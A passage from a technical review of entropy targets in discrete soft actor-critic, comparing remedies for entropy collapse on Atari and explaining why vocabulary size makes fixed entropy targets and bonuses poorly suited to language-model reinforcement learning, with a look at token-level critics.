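On MsPacman, the 0.98 target led to a near-random score, as the arithmetic predicts. The agent scored 253 after a million steps, barely above the 235 that Christodoulou lists for random play. Christodoulou's agent scored 691 with the same target after only 100,000 steps, so the implementation or the length of training also matters. The shorter run may have ended before α had pushed the policy's entropy all the way to the target.

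The case for the schedule is weaker than Xu and colleagues make it. They write that it was best in 8 of the 24 environments, more than any constant target, but by their own scores the constant 0.5 was also best in 8. The schedule scored higher than 0.5 in 13 environments and lower in 11. Two of its eight wins were by tiny margins, such as 4,717.67 to 4,716.66 on Krull. It also had the lowest of the four settings' scores in four games, including CrazyClimber, where it averaged 4 points and the 0.98 target averaged 3,561. With three runs per score, the results support avoiding extreme targets in most games but don't establish that a schedule is better than a moderate constant.

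### When the policy cannot reach a low target

Xu and colleagues also plotted α and entropy during training. On MsPacman with the lowest target, 0.022 nats, entropy stalled near 0.1 and α decayed exponentially. They attribute this to some of the game's actions having almost the same effect. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(Q/α), so two actions with equal Q-values have equal probability however small α becomes, which prevents entropy from falling further. A policy that was certain in six states out of seven and split evenly between two equivalent actions in the seventh would average 0.1 nats.

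The gap therefore never closes, and the rule keeps lowering α. On BattleZone, where the minimum entropy is close to zero, the policy could reach the same relative target, and α did not decay this way. The policy reached a target of half the maximum entropy in both games.

It is less clear that the decay did harm. On MsPacman, the average score with the lowest target was slightly higher than with the middle one, although the runs varied four times as much. The schedule lowers the target only after the policy has reached the previous value, which keeps α from collapsing early. But the last cut can still leave the target below what the policy can reach, and α then falls as it would under a low constant target.

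Waiting for the policy before lowering the target seems to matter. Xu and colleagues tried a version that lowered the target at fixed times, from 0.98 of the maximum to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and finally 0.01, over a million steps. On MsPacman this version did much worse than TES-SAC, and α became extremely high early in training. Setting the limit on the standard deviation to 0.03, 0.05 or 0.07 changed how fast the target fell but had little effect on the score.

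They also applied the schedule to soft Q-learning, which has no policy network and computes its action probabilities directly as exp(Q/α). Each cut in the target entropy caused a sudden drop in α, which immediately changed the agent's behaviour. On Seaquest, the reward fell to zero after one of these drops. A separate policy network takes time to adjust to changes in α, which gives the critic a steadier training target.

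### A rival diagnosis

In *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) argued that unstable policies and underestimated Q-values were bigger problems than the target.

The instability arises because the critic's training target includes the policy's entropy. When the policy changes abruptly, its entropy changes too, which shifts the target and makes the critic's estimates less accurate. Training the policy on those estimates then pushes it in the wrong direction. In one run of 10 million steps on Asterix, entropy dropped quickly early on and the policy settled on a poor strategy. Entropy later rose again, but the score did not improve.

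Q-values come out low because soft actor-critic uses the lower of two critics' estimates to counteract overestimation. If one critic's estimate is already too low, taking the minimum keeps the error. The agent then explores actions less when they look worse than they are, especially if rewards are rare. Zhou and colleagues found that discrete soft actor-critic's estimates stayed below the true values on Frostbite and MsPacman. With a single critic, the estimates were too high, but the agent scored much better.

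Their first remedy is an entropy penalty. The replay buffer stores the policy's entropy at the time it took each action, H_old, and the policy's loss gains the term

β · ½(H_old − H)²

with β at 0.5. The term slows changes in entropy without specifying what the entropy should be. For the critics, they use the average of the two estimates in place of the minimum, and add a limit called Q-clip. If y is the critic's training target and Q′ is the estimate of its slow-moving copy, the loss is the larger of

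(Q − y)² and (Q′ + clip(Q − Q′, −c, c) − y)²

Once Q has moved more than c from Q′ towards y, the clipped term is larger and has no gradient, so the critic stops updating until its copy, Q′, comes within c of Q. The paper sets c to 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues trained on the same 20 games as Christodoulou, with three runs each. On a scale where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is a human player, the scores after 10 million steps were:

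| Algorithm | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete soft actor-critic | 151.4% | 90.8% |
| Rainbow | 187.4% | 79.2% |
| With entropy penalty, averaged critics and Q-clip | 220.0% | 114.1% |

Their paper also reports a far larger advantage after a million steps, 38.5 percent against 0.5 percent for discrete soft actor-critic. That comparison is invalid because the discrete soft actor-critic scores are Christodoulou's published results from 100,000 steps.

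At 10 million steps, the modified algorithm scored higher than the original in 14 games, lower in five and the same in one. In separate tests on six games, the entropy penalty helped in all six and the new critic loss helped in five. The modified algorithm also won more often in Honor of Kings, a commercial battle game. Frostbite is a puzzling exception. The paper uses it as an example of underestimated Q-values, and its learning curves show the new critic loss far ahead, but its list of final scores gives the full method 646 points and the original 4,806.

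These results don't directly test Xu and colleagues' explanation. The printed algorithm includes the α update, but Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) report in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* that the Atari runs used a fixed coefficient instead of automatic tuning. Without a target entropy, those runs can't show whether the target was at fault.

### Taking entropy out of the critic

Asad and colleagues tested both diagnoses and reached a third. They removed entropy from the critic's training target, so the critic estimates future reward alone, as it does in PPO. They kept the entropy term in the policy's loss and still updated α automatically towards a fixed target.

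An experiment on four Atari games compared a constant α with one that adjusted itself, each with and without entropy in the critic. With a constant α tuned for each game, the algorithm performed well whether or not the critic included entropy. With a self-adjusting α, it performed well only when the critic left entropy out. Neither the fixed target nor the critic's entropy term was therefore enough to cause the failure alone. The failure came from combining an α that changes during training with a critic whose targets depend on α.

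They then compared the modified algorithm with both earlier remedies on the 20 games, with five runs of 10 million steps each. The scores below are averages over the middle half of all runs, scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human play.

| Version | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No entropy in the critic, one critic | 0.92 | 0.82 to 1.03 |
| No entropy in the critic, lower of two critics | 0.95 | 0.82 to 1.08 |
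| Zhou and colleagues' method | 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
| Xu and colleagues' schedule | 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| DQN, a standard method without an actor | 0.78 | 0.76 to 0.81 |

Using the lower of two critics' estimates did no harm here, which counts against underestimation as the main cause. Zhou and colleagues' other explanation, that instability spreads through the entropy term in the critic's target, seems better supported. Their penalty slows the changes in entropy, whereas Asad and colleagues' modification keeps those changes from reaching the critic's targets.

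The evidence against Xu and colleagues' schedule is less direct. A fixed target can evidently work well, but this comparison tested the schedule with entropy still in the critic, and nobody has shown whether it would help without that term. Zhou and colleagues note that the TES-SAC code is not public, and their reimplementation fell short of the published scores, so the 0.72 may understate the method.

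Asad and colleagues also found partial support for Xu and colleagues. On Alien and BeamRider, the original algorithm did badly and its entropy collapsed, but lowering the learning rate for α improved performance. Asad and colleagues read this as support for the view that a fixed target causes collapse. However, the lower learning rate slowed the adjustment of α and did not change the target, so the result is better evidence that the feedback between α, the policy and the critic was too fast.

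In a further test, the critic had an entropy term with its own constant weight, chosen separately for each game from values between 0.001 and 0.5. The score was 0.95, about the same as with no entropy in the critic. The weights that most often worked best were 0.001 and 0.01. A small constant term is evidently harmless, though finding its weight takes a search for each game.

Discrete soft actor-critic needed the policy's own entropy term. Without either entropy term, it scored −0.01, no better than random play. A related method that keeps each new policy close to the previous one scored 1.12 with no entropy terms when it took ten gradient steps on the policy per update, but failed with one. Limiting policy change can therefore partly replace an entropy bonus.

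Removing entropy from the critic weakens the convergence guarantee, because the policy and the critic no longer optimize the same objective. For problems small enough to store in a table, Asad and colleagues prove that their method still converges, but only to within some distance of the best policy under the soft objective. Their bound on that distance is proportional to α ln|A|.

### Combining the remedies

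*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, from November 2026, uses a falling target and averaged critics for discrete actions. The target starts at 0.89 ln|A| and falls linearly to a tenth of that by the end of training. With nine actions, it would fall from 1.96 nats to 0.20, which lets the probability of the preferred action rise from 38 to 97 percent. The schedule depends only on time, like the one that did badly in Xu and colleagues' test, but its target starts lower and falls gradually.

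Every version of soft actor-critic in the paper uses this schedule, and its experiments compare other aspects of the critic, so they provide no evidence about which diagnosis is right. Asad and colleagues' experiments remain the most direct test, and they support removing entropy from the critic before working on a schedule.

### The same fraction with more actions

A target fraction of ln|A| that works for one action set may not work for another. In *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026), a target of half the maximum entropy worked well in the paper's standard environments but failed in a shooting task with 300 actions, where the automatically tuned α overpowered the reward. That task needed a fraction of 0.1 or 0.2.

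Part of the explanation is that half the maximum entropy always corresponds to a perplexity of √|A|, which is 3 effective choices with nine actions and 17 with 300. If one action is best and the others share the remaining probability equally, the best action can have a probability of 74 percent with nine actions and 62 percent with 300. With 300 actions, lowering the target to 0.2 or 0.1 of the maximum entropy raises that probability to 87 or 94 percent, respectively.

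The paper's other explanation is that the entropy term in the critic penalises the agent for making progress. After the agent hits a target, fewer actions are optimal, so the states that follow offer a smaller entropy reward. Removing entropy from the critic should eliminate this penalty. Asad and colleagues found large gains from doing so on 20 console games with 18 to 468 actions, but they did not test the shooting task.

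*TAAC* (2021), which trains agents that can repeat their previous action, sets the target in a way that is easier to interpret. The user chooses δ, the total probability left for actions other than the preferred one, and the program computes

H_target = −δ ln(δ/(|A| − 1)) − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ)

This is the formula from the nine-action example with δ = 1 − p. A δ of 0.05 gives a target of 0.30 nats with nine actions and 0.48 with 300, or 14 and 8 percent of the maximum. To keep the preferred action's probability the same, the fraction has to shrink as the number of actions grows, and it would have to be smaller still for a language model's vocabulary. The formula still assumes one preferred action and equal probabilities for the others. In a game like MsPacman, where several actions can be equally good, the same target leaves less randomness for exploring the rest.

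## Why a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens has no natural target

The Qwen models, which many of the experiments below use, choose each token from a vocabulary of 151,643. The maximum entropy is ln 151,643, or 11.93 nats, so the target Christodoulou used for Atari games, 98 percent of the maximum, would be 11.69 nats. At that entropy, the perplexity is about 119,000, and the intended token can have a probability of at most about 3 percent, which it reaches when all the other tokens are equally likely.

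Smaller fractions also fail. The table illustrates this by repeating the calculation for other targets, assuming that each position has one intended token and that the other tokens share the remaining probability equally.

| Share of the maximum | Target (nats) | Perplexity | Probability of the intended token | Chance of 100 intended tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 11.69 | 119,000 | 3% | practically zero |
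| 50% | 5.96 | 389 | 56% | practically zero |
| 10% | 1.19 | 3.3 | 92% | 0.03% |
| 1.7% | 0.20 | 1.2 | 98.9% | 31% |

A target of half the maximum entropy was reasonable for many Atari games, but it would make a language policy produce noise. TAAC's formula, which sets the target from the probability left for all other actions, does little better. With 5 percent left for the other tokens, the formula gives a target of 0.79 nats, and a policy that met this target in the way the formula assumes would write, on average, one unintended token in every 20.

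The last row is the target of 0.2 nats that *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) sets for its reasoning models, a value chosen in practice rather than computed from vocabulary size. There is no accepted way to choose such a target, and *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) notes that the best entropy level during training remains unclear.

### Equal entropy from good alternatives or from junk

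Suppose a model is almost certain of the next token, with an entropy of 0.2 nats at that position. That entropy could come from a single sensible alternative with a probability of 5 percent, such as "so" in place of "thus", or from a total probability of 1.15 percent spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, nearly all of which makes no sense at that point.

A target of 0.2 nats permits both cases, but their effects on a 1,000-token response differ. If every position were like the first case, the model would write the alternative about 50 times and the text would still read normally. If every position were like the second, the response would contain 11 or 12 junk tokens on average, and the chance of it containing none would be about 1 in 100,000.

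Junk tokens can add the same entropy with less than a quarter of the probability because moving probability to a rarer token raises entropy more. Moving a little probability from a token with probability p to one with probability q raises entropy by ln(p/q) per unit moved. If the probability comes from a top token at 95 percent, the gain per unit is 2.9 for an alternative at 5 percent and 16 for a junk token at one in ten million.

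*TRE* generalizes the argument about junk tokens. If invalid tokens have a total probability of ε at each step, the chance of a coherent response of T tokens shrinks as (1 − ε)^T. Its experiments on response length fit this account. On MATH, a set of competition problems, entropy weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 helped when responses were limited to 512 tokens, but every weight hurt when the limit was 4,096. On Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a total, a weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points with a limit of 32 tokens. With a limit of 512, the same weight lowered accuracy from ordinary PPO's 64.1% to zero.

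The formula assumes that one invalid token ruins a response, which is too strict if the model can notice and correct a slip. The experiments also measured accuracy, not the leaked probability. In the main comparison, with a weight of 0.001 and a limit of 8,192 tokens, the smaller model's accuracy on MATH fell only from 57.04 to 56.64 percent, so the leak in that run must have been far below 1.15 percent per token.

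*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also points out that two distributions with identical entropy can differ sharply, and it tests an entropy bonus on a small task. The policy chooses among four actions three times, and six of the 64 possible sequences earn a reward. Without the bonus, GRPO settled on one of the six. With it, GRPO found all six, but only 48 percent of its sequences earned a reward because the bonus also put probability on unrewarded ones.

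That leak occurred with only four actions, so a large vocabulary can't have caused it. The bonus was probably too strong. At the exact optimum of the entropy-regularised objective, 48 percent corresponds to an α of about 0.46, and an α of 0.1 would give 99.96 percent. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the weights in its runs aren't directly comparable. A large vocabulary makes the problem worse by lowering the α at which junk tokens get most of the probability.

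### How a small change in α becomes a large change in entropy

For a single decision, the optimal policy picks each token with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). If one of N tokens has Q = 1 and the rest have Q = 0, the odds of picking that token over all the others combined are exp(1/α) to N − 1. The table, also an illustration, compares nine actions with a full vocabulary.

| Number of actions | α | Probability of the good action | Entropy (nats) | Share of the maximum |
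|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.25 | 87% | 0.65 | 29% |
| 9 | 0.50 | 48% | 1.77 | 81% |
| 151,643 | 0.05 | 99.97% | 0.007 | 0.06% |
| 151,643 | 0.06 | 99.1% | 0.15 | 1.3% |
| 151,643 | 0.07 | 91% | 1.33 | 11% |
| 151,643 | 0.08 | 64% | 4.96 | 42% |
| 151,643 | 0.10 | 13% | 10.80 | 91% |

Doubling the temperature α from 0.25 to 0.5 nearly triples the entropy when there are nine actions, but with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, doubling it from 0.05 to 0.1 takes the policy from almost deterministic to almost uniform.

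The good token has half the probability when α = 1/ln(N − 1), which is 0.48 for nine actions and 0.084 for the vocabulary. Near that point, entropy rises by about ln²(N − 1)/4 nats per unit increase in ln α, so a 1 percent increase in α adds 0.01 nats with nine actions and 0.36 nats with the vocabulary. The usable range is narrow even at low entropy. In this example, raising α from 0.061 to 0.068 raises entropy from 0.2 nats to 1 nat, at which point 6 percent of sampled tokens are junk.

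This tipping point also depends on how much a junk token reduces the expected reward. If a junk token ruins the response, the reduction equals the probability that the response would otherwise have succeeded. For a problem that the model solves 90 percent of the time, the good token's probability falls to one half at an α of 0.075. For one that it solves 10 percent of the time, this happens at 0.0084. An α of 0.03 would therefore leave the easy problem's text intact but make the hard problem's text noise. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, but this doesn't remove the difference because the standard deviation is 0.3 for both problems.

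Real training changes the policy gradually and may not reach these optima. Still, *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a nearly uniform distribution over the first token after training with an ordinary bonus. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, entropy collapsed at a constant weight of 0.0001 and exploded at 0.0005. Because 0.0005 is more than 150 times smaller than the tipping point of 0.084, the formula can't be the whole explanation. It assumes that the value of every token is known, which isn't the case in GRPO.

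### One average over very uneven positions

In language-model training, an entropy target normally applies to the average over all positions, but entropy varies widely between them. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it at more than a million positions in Qwen3-8B's answers to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, sampled at a temperature of 1. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64 percent of positions and above 0.672 at only 20 percent. The highest fifth therefore contributed at least 0.13 nats to the average, while the lowest half contributed at most 0.005.

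Wang and colleagues call the tokens with the highest average entropy forking tokens. These included "however", "since" and "suppose", which open a new step or change the direction of the reasoning. The tokens with the lowest average entropy were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The pattern lasts through training. After 1,360 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, 86.67 percent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same as before training.

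They also changed the sampling temperature separately for positions with entropy above 0.672 nats (the forks) and for those below it. Raising the temperature at the forks gave much better scores than raising it elsewhere, and raising it elsewhere could make the text nonsensical. Lowering it did more harm at the forks than elsewhere.

A policy can raise its average entropy at positions with several valid tokens or at positions with only one, and the average doesn't show which. Suppose a fifth of positions have several valid tokens and an entropy of 1 nat, and the rest have one valid token and no entropy, for an average of 0.2 nats. If a user raises the target to 0.3, the policy could meet it by going from 1 to 1.5 nats at the positions with several valid tokens, which raises the effective number of choices there from 2.7 to 4.5. It could also meet the target by adding 0.1 nats everywhere.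 At a position with only one valid token, that would spread about 0.55 percent of the probability over invalid tokens. A 1,000-token response has 800 such positions, so it would contain four or five invalid tokens on average.

Soft actor-critic also averages entropy over states, and its policy network can give each state a different spread. Wang and colleagues say that traditional reinforcement learning, unlike language models, has uniform entropy because its policies use a normal distribution with a preset standard deviation. That is true of some PPO implementations but not of soft actor-critic. Language models differ in that adding entropy in the wrong states causes larger mistakes.

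Wang and colleagues conclude that a uniform entropy bonus is a poor fit because it raises entropy at the many positions where it should stay low. Their sampling experiment supports this only indirectly, since it changed how a finished model wrote and did not train one with a bonus. The gradient also complicates their argument. The derivative of entropy with respect to token a's logit is

−π(a|s)[ln π(a|s) + H]

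where H is the entropy at that position. If two tokens have probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, the upward push on the less likely one is 0.18. If one token has 99.99 percent and the others share the rest equally, the push on all the others together is 0.002. A bonus with the same weight everywhere therefore acts much more weakly where the model is already certain. There are more such positions, however, and all positions share the same network weights, so a change meant for one can spread to others.

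Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from work in which planning tokens had higher entropy than tokens that carry out a step. They recommend regularising entropy token by token rather than over the whole sequence. Such a method would still need a way to identify which tokens have good alternatives, since entropy at a position can also be high because probability is spread over poor tokens.

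### Shen's bounds

In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, Shen (2025) offers a formal explanation of why entropy bonuses help less with language models than with robots and games. Shen gives every token its own logit in every state and bounds the gap between the best possible reward on a prompt and the policy's reward.

The first proposition covers training without an entropy bonus. It has two parts:

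- The length of the reward gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy, summed over the response. As entropy approaches zero, the gradient vanishes and learning stops.
- If training has reduced the gradient's length to ε, the gap is at most ε|D|√L/p*. Here |D| is the number of prompts, L is the maximum response length and p* is the probability of the most likely optimal response.

The second proposition adds a bonus with weight α. If the gradient of this new objective has length at most ε, then

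gap ≤ ε²/(2αC) + αL ln(|A|/|A*|^(1/L))

where A* is the set of optimal responses to the prompt and C is a quantity that depends on the policy. The first term contains ε² in place of ε, so it shrinks faster as training converges. The second term is the bias that the bonus introduces, and it remains even when ε is zero.

The bias term can also be written as α(L ln|A| − ln|A*|). Here L ln|A| is the highest entropy any policy can have over a full response, and ln|A*| is the highest entropy of a policy that produces only optimal responses. The bias therefore grows with the response length and with ln|A|, and shrinks when more responses are optimal.

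In one of Shen's experiments, the ordinary entropy bonus had a weight of 0.002 and the maximum response length was 3,072 tokens. With a vocabulary of 151,643 and a single optimal response, the bias term is 73, while a mathematics problem earns a reward of at most 1. If ten tokens were acceptable at every position, the bias term would still be 59. It would fall below 1 only if about 129,000 tokens were acceptable at every position. For a game with nine actions, 100 steps and one optimal sequence, the same weight gives a bias term of 0.44.

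A bound of 73 doesn't predict what will happen in training, because the loss can't exceed 1. In that experiment, the ordinary bonus averaged 0.452 over six benchmarks and GRPO without it averaged 0.450, so the bonus barely helped but did no visible harm. The bound is loose because the proof replaces the policy's actual entropy with the largest possible entropy. Using an actual entropy of 0.2 nats per token instead would reduce the bias term to at most 1.2, 60 times smaller. Most of the ln|A| in the bound therefore comes from allowing entropy to rise without limit, and keeping entropy near a low target would remove that part.

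Large vocabularies are also a problem for the first term. C includes the square of the smallest probability that the policy gives any token. With 151,643 tokens, this square is at most about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, and the proof divides it by the number of possible partial responses. Shen says that the improvement from ε to ε² requires C to stay away from zero, a condition that is hard to satisfy for a language model.

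Shen also tested the effect of having few good actions in a synthetic, single-step task with 100,000 actions. Between 1 and 15 of them are optimal and earn a reward of 1, another 500 earn 0.2, and the rest earn nothing. The policy is a table of logits, and the optimal actions start with somewhat higher logits than most others, to imitate pretraining. Each update uses 64 samples, and the results are averaged over 20 runs. The entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when 5 or 1 were. Shen's remedy, which computes entropy over only the more likely actions, still helped in those cases.

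The test is consistent with the claim that sparse optimal actions make a bonus less useful. The bias term doesn't explain the result, because it is less than 0.01 at the weights selected by grid search, 0.0005 to 0.0007. Larger weights may have done more harm, which would explain why they weren't selected. At the selected weights, the main difficulty is probably finding an optimal action. From the starting logits, a batch would contain one about once in 40 updates when there are 15 optimal actions, and about once in 580 when there is only one.

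The starting policy also has an entropy of about 11 nats out of a maximum of 11.5, while a pretrained language model is already nearly certain of the next token at most positions. Because each episode has only one step, the test cannot show whether the harm grows with response length, which is half of Shen's explanation.

### Whether rewards can separate policies with equal entropy

A defender of the target-entropy rule could reply that the target was meant to work together with the reward, which should favour a policy that uses good alternatives over one that uses bad ones.

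This is largely right if the soft Q-function is accurate. Suppose the best token is worth 1, one other token is a sensible alternative, and the rest are worth 0. The table shows the optimal policy at an entropy of 0.2 nats for three values of the alternative. This illustration treats all 1,000 positions as alike.

| Value of the alternative | α | Probability of the alternative | Probability of junk | Chance of no junk in 1,000 tokens |
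|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.034 | 5% | 0.000003% | 99.997% |
| 0.7 | 0.060 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.001% |

The alternative token supplies almost all the entropy when it is nearly as good as the best token. If it is clearly worse, the optimal policy meets the entropy target mostly by spreading a small probability over 150,000 junk tokens, which loses less reward than getting the same entropy from the alternative. In real text, many alternatives reduce the reward only slightly. For example, replacing "thus" with "so" hardly changes the chance of a correct answer.

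The highest safe target depends on how many nearly equally good continuations the text has, averaged over positions. That number differs between a proof and a short story and between easy and hard prompts, and it changes as the model learns. Vocabulary size can't be used to estimate it, because adding 50,000 tokens from other languages would raise ln|A| without adding any good ways to continue an English sentence.

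GRPO has no soft Q-function and learns from the tokens it samples. Peng and colleagues give the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to the logits as 1 − π for the sampled token and −π for each of the others, where π is the token's own probability. GRPO multiplies this gradient by the response's advantage. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* explains that a positive advantage therefore lowers the probability of unsampled tokens and a negative advantage raises it, regardless of those tokens' value. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) derives the same dependence on each unsampled token's probability.

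For example, suppose the top token has a probability of 94 percent, a sensible alternative has 5 percent, and all the junk tokens together have 1 percent. The model samples the top token, and the response has an advantage of +1. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the update raises the top token's logit by 0.06, lowers the alternative's by 0.05, and hardly changes each junk token's. Relative to the top token, the alternative's logit falls by 0.11 and each junk token's by about 0.06, so the update suppresses the alternative almost twice as strongly as the junk tokens.

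Sampling the alternative can correct this, and the model samples it once in every 20 visits. The model samples some junk token once in every 100 visits, but each sample gives direct evidence about only that token. If the junk tokens share the 1 percent equally, a particular one would come up about once in 15 million visits. Shared network weights may extend what the model learns to similar tokens, but the gradient doesn't guarantee this.

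Shen shows that the expected gradient moves each token's logit in proportion to the token's probability times its advantage. If a junk token is bad enough, this average downward push exceeds the upward push from the entropy bonus. But software can compute the entropy term over the entire vocabulary at every position, so the term pushes up every junk token at every update, while the downward push comes mostly from the rare samples in which the token appears. This imbalance may help explain why entropy can explode at entropy weights far below the tipping point for an exact policy.

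If every response in a group contains enough junk to fail, all the advantages are zero and only the entropy term still has a gradient.

The critic in Christodoulou's version of soft actor-critic avoids the sampling problem in principle. The policy update sums over the values of all actions, so a junk token's low value counts against it at every update, even if the policy has never chosen it. With 151,643 tokens, though, most of these values would be guesses. *Saffron-1* (2025) encountered this problem with a reward model that scores every possible next token at once. Some tokens, such as those from other languages, never appeared in its training data, so the output-layer parameters specific to them were never trained and kept their arbitrary initial values.

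One such error could distort the policy. In the first row of the last table, a junk token that the critic wrongly valued at 0.9 would be as likely as the sensible alternative. *Saffron-1* sets the scores of unseen tokens to minus infinity so they cannot be chosen.

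## Using the whole soft actor-critic algorithm with a language model

One can apply the whole soft actor-critic algorithm to a language model, including its critics, replay buffer and entropy-weighted values, or add only its rule for adjusting α to a method such as GRPO. In their June 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues describe the full algorithm as unexplored for language models. Existing methods use a critic only to reduce noise in the policy gradient, as PPO does, and don't train the policy directly on the critic's values. The survey attributes this gap to the computation needed to pass gradients through a large critic and to the size of the vocabulary.

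The first reason applies mainly to continuous actions. In SAC-Discrete, the critic's values enter the policy loss as constants, so no gradient passes through the critic. The gap is also narrower than the survey suggests, because several papers from 2024 and 2025 adapted parts of the algorithm to language models. These are early attempts on small models, and most avoid needing a critic with one output per token.

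### What a token-level critic costs

A critic in the style of SAC-Discrete outputs a value for every vocabulary entry at every position, or about 607 million values for a 4,000-token response from a Qwen model. The language model already produces as many logits, so an output layer of this size is practical. The size of the rest of the critic is a bigger problem, because it has to model the text about as well as the policy does. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates that a critic of matching capacity roughly doubles memory and compute. Soft actor-critic normally uses two critics, each with its own target network. With a seven-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, the policy and these four networks would take up 70 gigabytes, compared with 14 for the policy alone, before counting gradients and optimiser state.

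Late rewards make the critic slow to train. Soft actor-critic trains the value of each action on the estimated value of the next state. If the only reward arrives on the last token, the critic learns the value of that token first, then the one before it, and so on. Each step back passes through a target network, which takes about 200 updates to catch up if it moves 0.5 percent of the way toward the critic at each update. If the critic were a table with a separate entry for each position, the reward would need about 200,000 updates to affect the value of a token 1,000 positions earlier. A neural network shares what it learns between positions, which speeds this up, but reinforcement learning on language models often lasts only about a thousand steps.

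The usual remedy is to train on the outcome of many steps at once. But an older policy generated the steps in the replay buffer, so the outcome partly reflects how well that policy finished the response.

Rarely tried tokens add a third difficulty, since most of the critic's values for them would be guesses, like the arbitrary scores in *Saffron-1*.

### Critics with one value per position

Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so the token's value equals its immediate reward plus the value of the new text. A critic with a single output per position can provide the new text's value, but only for tokens the model wrote. Comparing all 151,643 candidate tokens at one position would require evaluating each resulting text separately.

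Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, trained critics of this kind for four models with 1.5 billion to 397 billion parameters. A checker gave each response +1 or −1 on its last token. They identified two obstacles to training the critic:

- The initial policy writes few long, correct responses, so the critic sees too few of them. They pretrained the critic on responses from policies of different strengths.
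- The newly added output layer produces much larger gradients than the rest of the network. Standard gradient clipping scales everything down together, which leaves the other layers barely learning. They started the output layer with small weights and raised the clipping threshold from 1 to 10.

The critic was trained on the final reward at every position, so the reward signal didn't have to pass back slowly, one step at a time. The policy's advantages combined the final reward with the critic's estimates at later tokens. The weighting depended on response length, so that about half of the final reward reached the first token directly.

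The 397-billion-parameter model averaged 87.3 over five benchmarks with the critic and 85.1 with a modern GRPO variant. The 35-billion-parameter model averaged 80.5 with the critic and 76.4 with the GRPO variant over seven benchmarks, but its critic result also reflects a prompt-selection method that the GRPO version didn't use. The 397-billion comparison is cleaner because it sampled prompts uniformly. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* warns that critics become numerically unstable under sparse or binary rewards. These results suggest that careful training can prevent this instability even in very large models.

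S3AC is still closer to PPO than to soft actor-critic. Its critic predicts reward but not future entropy, and it trains on fresh samples.

### SAC-GLAM and short lists of actions

The vocabulary problem disappears if the agent chooses among a few complete actions. Gaven, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *SAC-GLAM*, adapted SAC-Discrete to a language model that plays a text game. Each step works as follows:

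1. The game supplies a goal, a description of the scene and a list of possible actions, such as "Go to blue rose" or "Grasp".
2. The model computes the probability that each action's text would follow the prompt, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens.
3. A softmax over these totals gives the policy. This amounts to dividing each action's probability by the sum over the list.
4. The agent samples an action, and the replay buffer stores the result.
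5. A small network on top of the model's last layer reads the prompt together with one action and outputs a Q-value. The program repeats this for every action on the list.
6. The critic and policy train on batches from the buffer, with three steps of reward in each critic target.

Suppose the model gives three listed actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 percent, and the other 99 percent goes to text that isn't an action. Step 3 rescales the three probabilities to 60, 30 and 10 percent. The other text can't be chosen, adds nothing to the entropy and needs no Q-value. At most, an entropy bonus can make the agent choose uniformly at random among the valid actions. The agent also tries every listed action often enough for the critic to learn its value.

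Pretraining gives the policy useful knowledge but gives the critic none, so the critic's early errors could damage the policy. Gaven and colleagues therefore recommend a warm-up period in which only the critic trains. They also tested several critic designs in a simpler version of the game, with only two runs per design. Critics that read each action's text worked better than those that output all the Q-values at once, and letting the critic's gradients change the shared language model also helped.

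The main experiment used Flan-T5-base, a model with 250 million parameters, in a game with six objects. The agent had eight possible actions. It could walk to any of the six objects, pick one up or put one down. It had to complete one of 8,470 tasks and received a reward of 1 on success. Almost all the tasks had two parts, such as growing a plant and then an animal. In tests over 400,000 steps and four runs, SAC-GLAM needed fewer steps to learn than a PPO version of the same agent, but took more computing time.

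A second version added hindsight experience replay, which relabels part of a failed attempt with a goal the agent reached by accident. This version needed still fewer steps and about as much time as PPO. Relabelling depends on replay, which is a reason to adopt more of soft actor-critic than its temperature rule. The results cover one small game, and Gaven and colleagues report them as learning curves.

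SAC-GLAM tunes α automatically, but with a target entropy of 0. Since entropy is never negative, the dual update can only lower α. The initial α was 0.005, so even a uniform choice among eight actions added an entropy bonus of only 0.01 per step. If Adam adjusts log α at the stated learning rate of 0.002, α can fall by a factor of 20 in 1,500 updates, and the run had about 25,000 updates. The version with relabelling started with α at 0.05 and had a target entropy of 0.01 nats, which corresponds to choosing the preferred action 99.9 percent of the time. The PPO agent kept a constant entropy coefficient of 0.01.

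The experiment therefore supports using a critic and replay with a short action list, but not automatic entropy control. The method also needs the list because no program can score all of the about 10⁵¹⁸ possible 100-token answers from a Qwen vocabulary.

### Soft values for every token

*Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (Wen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) keeps the token as the unit that the policy chooses. Its method, ETPO, is for agents that write an action as free text, carry it out and then observe the result. ETPO comes closest to the full soft actor-critic algorithm because it learns a soft Q-function for every token.

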